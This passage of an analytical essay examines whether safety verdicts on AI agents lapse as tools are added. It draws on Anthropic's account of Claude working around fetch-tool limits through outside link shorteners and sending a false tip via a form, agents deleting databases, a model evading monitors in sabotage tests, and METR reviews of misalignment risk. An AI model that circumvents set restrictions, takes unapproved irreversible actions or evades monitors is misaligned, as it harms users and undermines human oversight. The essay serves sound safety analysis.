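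Anthropic considers all the cases in its October account to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. That seems fair for the tip, but the low impact in these cases depended partly on luck and on other people's defences, such as a spam filter.

#### Working around a restriction

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

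Additional tools matter more when an agent keeps looking for a way around obstacles, because it may try any tool it has, including those its user connected for another purpose. In the link-shortening cases, a small example, Claude used free services elsewhere on the web to get around the limits Anthropic had set on the fetch tool. An assessment based on the tool's stated limits would have underestimated what the system could reach.

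#### Would a confirmation step have helped?

If the agent had needed a person's approval before submitting any form, it probably would never have sent the false tip. Confirmation is the simplest protection against irreversible actions, and most consumer agents have some version of it.

Somebody has to decide in advance which actions need approval. Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The list covered the obvious dangers but did not rule out submitting forms in general. A rule covering every form would be safer, but search boxes are forms too, so the user would have to approve each search. People who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading them, or turn them off where the product allows it.

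According to Stein, agents in live use have caused several serious accidents, including deleting databases and exposing hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes these accidents to the agents having tools that can take irreversible actions. An agent with only reasoning tools can still mislead its user, but it cannot delete anything.

#### Safer models, larger consequences

Models have meanwhile become better behaved on many tests, which could offset the effect of more powerful tools. A rough formula makes the comparison easier. If people give agents N tasks, a share p of them go wrong, and each failure does harm h on average, the expected harm is

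H = N × p × h

Better training and safeguards reduce p. More users and more tools raise N, and more powerful tools raise h. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra:

18.8 / 3.4 ≈ 5.5

Expected harm would therefore return to its old level if people gave the new model 5.5 times as many such tasks, or if each failure did 5.5 times as much damage. OpenAI designed those tasks to provoke mistakes, so the percentages themselves do not apply to everyday use. The growth in personal agents during 2026 could easily have exceeded a factor of 5.5. Still, most of the added tasks may be trivial, in which case h would fall as N rose. Nobody has published figures on everyday failures good enough to show which effect is larger.

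### The case for connecting tools early

Anthropic and OpenAI both had reasons for connecting tools before they had solved the safety problems. Neither company claimed that testing before release would be enough.

When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, it judged that adding the capability to a weak model, and learning to deal with the problems while mistakes did little harm, was probably better than waiting and adding it for the first time to a model that already posed catastrophic risks. The argument is persuasive, especially since Anthropic could not entirely control when models gained such tools. Outsiders had built Auto-GPT within weeks of GPT-4's release, and a developer that held back its own tools might have learned less while others connected theirs anyway.

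Claude became much better at resisting prompt injection in the browser between 2025 and 2026, which also fits the argument that releasing tools helps developers make them safer. Anthropic had two years to learn from real users and attackers, who produce situations that would be hard to invent in a laboratory, though it might have made much the same progress without releasing anything.

OpenAI presented the slow introduction of plugins in 2023 as part of its "iterative deployment" approach. It planned to study how a small first group used them before expanding access. Under this approach, the safety assessment at release is provisional, and testing continues while the small group uses the tools. OpenAI acknowledged that plugins could raise the risk from "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model in new domains", which is close to saying that a model's errors are more harmful when it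 can take more kinds of action.

#### What early release assumes about stronger models

Anthropic's argument depends on lessons from weak models carrying over to strong ones. For prompt injection they probably do, at least in part, because the attack works the same way however capable the model is. They may carry over less well to problems that weak models can't cause. For example, developers learn little about how a model might deliberately evade a monitor by studying one that clicks the wrong button.

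The argument also depends on timing. In 2024, Anthropic's models needed only its Level 2 safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI was launching Dots on a model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, so a model that was already dangerous in one domain was gaining new access. This is close to the situation Anthropic had wanted to avoid. But OpenAI had been running agents for well over a year and tested the new scaffold before launch, so it already had the experience that early release was supposed to provide. However, the stakes are no longer low for the strongest models, as they were when the original decision was made on that basis.

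Gradual deployment depends on problems showing up while the group is still small, which works well for common failures. Anthropic's first trial of Claude for Chrome had 1,000 users. If a failure affects one user in ten, the trial is almost certain to reveal it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance of seeing it even once is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The same failure would affect about 1,000 people once ten million were using the product. That is tolerable if each of them receives an unwanted grocery order and the company then fixes the fault, but not if a single failure could cause a disaster. Gradual deployment is therefore least useful for the worst outcomes. It also assumes that a model will behave later as it does in the small trial. This is true of ordinary programs and probably of most current models, but it might not be true of a model that could hide its aims until it had wider access.

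Both companies also assume that they could restrict access again if a stronger model turned out to be unsafe with it. This is technically simple but gets commercially harder as more customers come to rely on their agents, and a rival may keep offering what the cautious company has withdrawn.

### Low risk because of limited ability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote the review for METR and published it on 20 October, eleven days after Anthropic published its account of the unintended actions.

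The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

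The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

If a model was judged low-risk mainly because it couldn't do much damage, any new tool that lets it do more weakens that verdict. New tools matter less if the verdict was based on the model reliably avoiding harm to people, and giving such a model a bank login would do little to change it. METR's judgement was closer to the first case, which makes it one of the best pieces of evidence that release verdicts need an expiry date.

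It is weaker evidence that tools in particular will end them. A new model normally adds far more ability than a new connector, and it also gets new tests. METR thought the risk was low even though Anthropic's staff were already using these models as agents with wide access to the company's own systems, so one more plugin would be unlikely to change that assessment.

METR (2026) had reached a similar judgement about a different danger in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field. Experience after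 release can therefore strengthen a safety judgement as well as weaken it, which is an argument for gradual deployment.

By autumn the margin looked narrower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

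Assessments like these come with a date, which partly answers the complaint that verdicts stop being valid. Another example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Assessing agents in use can take account of tools that arrived after a model's release. So far, though, this kind of assessment has covered the developers' own agents, not the millions of combinations that customers put together.

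### From a lapsed verdict to a catastrophe

None of this yet supports the strong conclusion, that granting a model more access after release could lead to a catastrophe. For that, several other things would have to be true:

- The model could do catastrophic damage with the new access, with no other skill missing.
- Something would lead it to do so, such as misaligned aims, a malicious user or the same error in a great many agents.
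- Other barriers, such as a bank's own checks or a plant operator's manual controls, would fail.
- Nobody would notice and stop it in time.

A simplified way to combine them is

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(acts, if able) × P(not stopped, if it acts)

If a model lacks the ability to cause a harm, giving it a login makes no difference. This is why tests with very strong tools are so valuable for guarding against the worst outcomes, even though they reveal little about everyday mistakes. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra indicates that this ability is no longer negligible in cybersecurity.

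There is less evidence that a model would act on its own. Anthropic studied its cybersecurity incidents and concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they were given, and sometimes tried to stop the task. They never tried to conceal their actions or coordinate with other agents. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that current models would exploit new access for purposes of their own, but they are not conclusive, because METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a more serious problem.

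That reassurance is much weaker when the user is malicious, because the user can instruct the model to attack. According to Stein, people exploited code-execution tools for cyber-espionage in 2025. In such cases, the strong conclusion requires an attacker who can get past the safeguards or uses a model without any, and access to a target where the damage would be very large, but it doesn't require the model to have hidden aims.

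Many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in every product built on it, even if neither the model nor the user is malicious. Stein warns that a single bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. This would be catastrophic only if agents had write access to such systems on a large scale and the systems lacked independent limits. Most action tools so far support medium-stakes work.

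The last factor in the formula may rise with the first, since a model that is better at attacking computers may also be better at evading a monitor, as Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's sabotage tests. If both rise, the risk from a given login would grow faster than either factor alone, and a company that had approved that login for a weaker model would have reason to reconsider it with each model upgrade.
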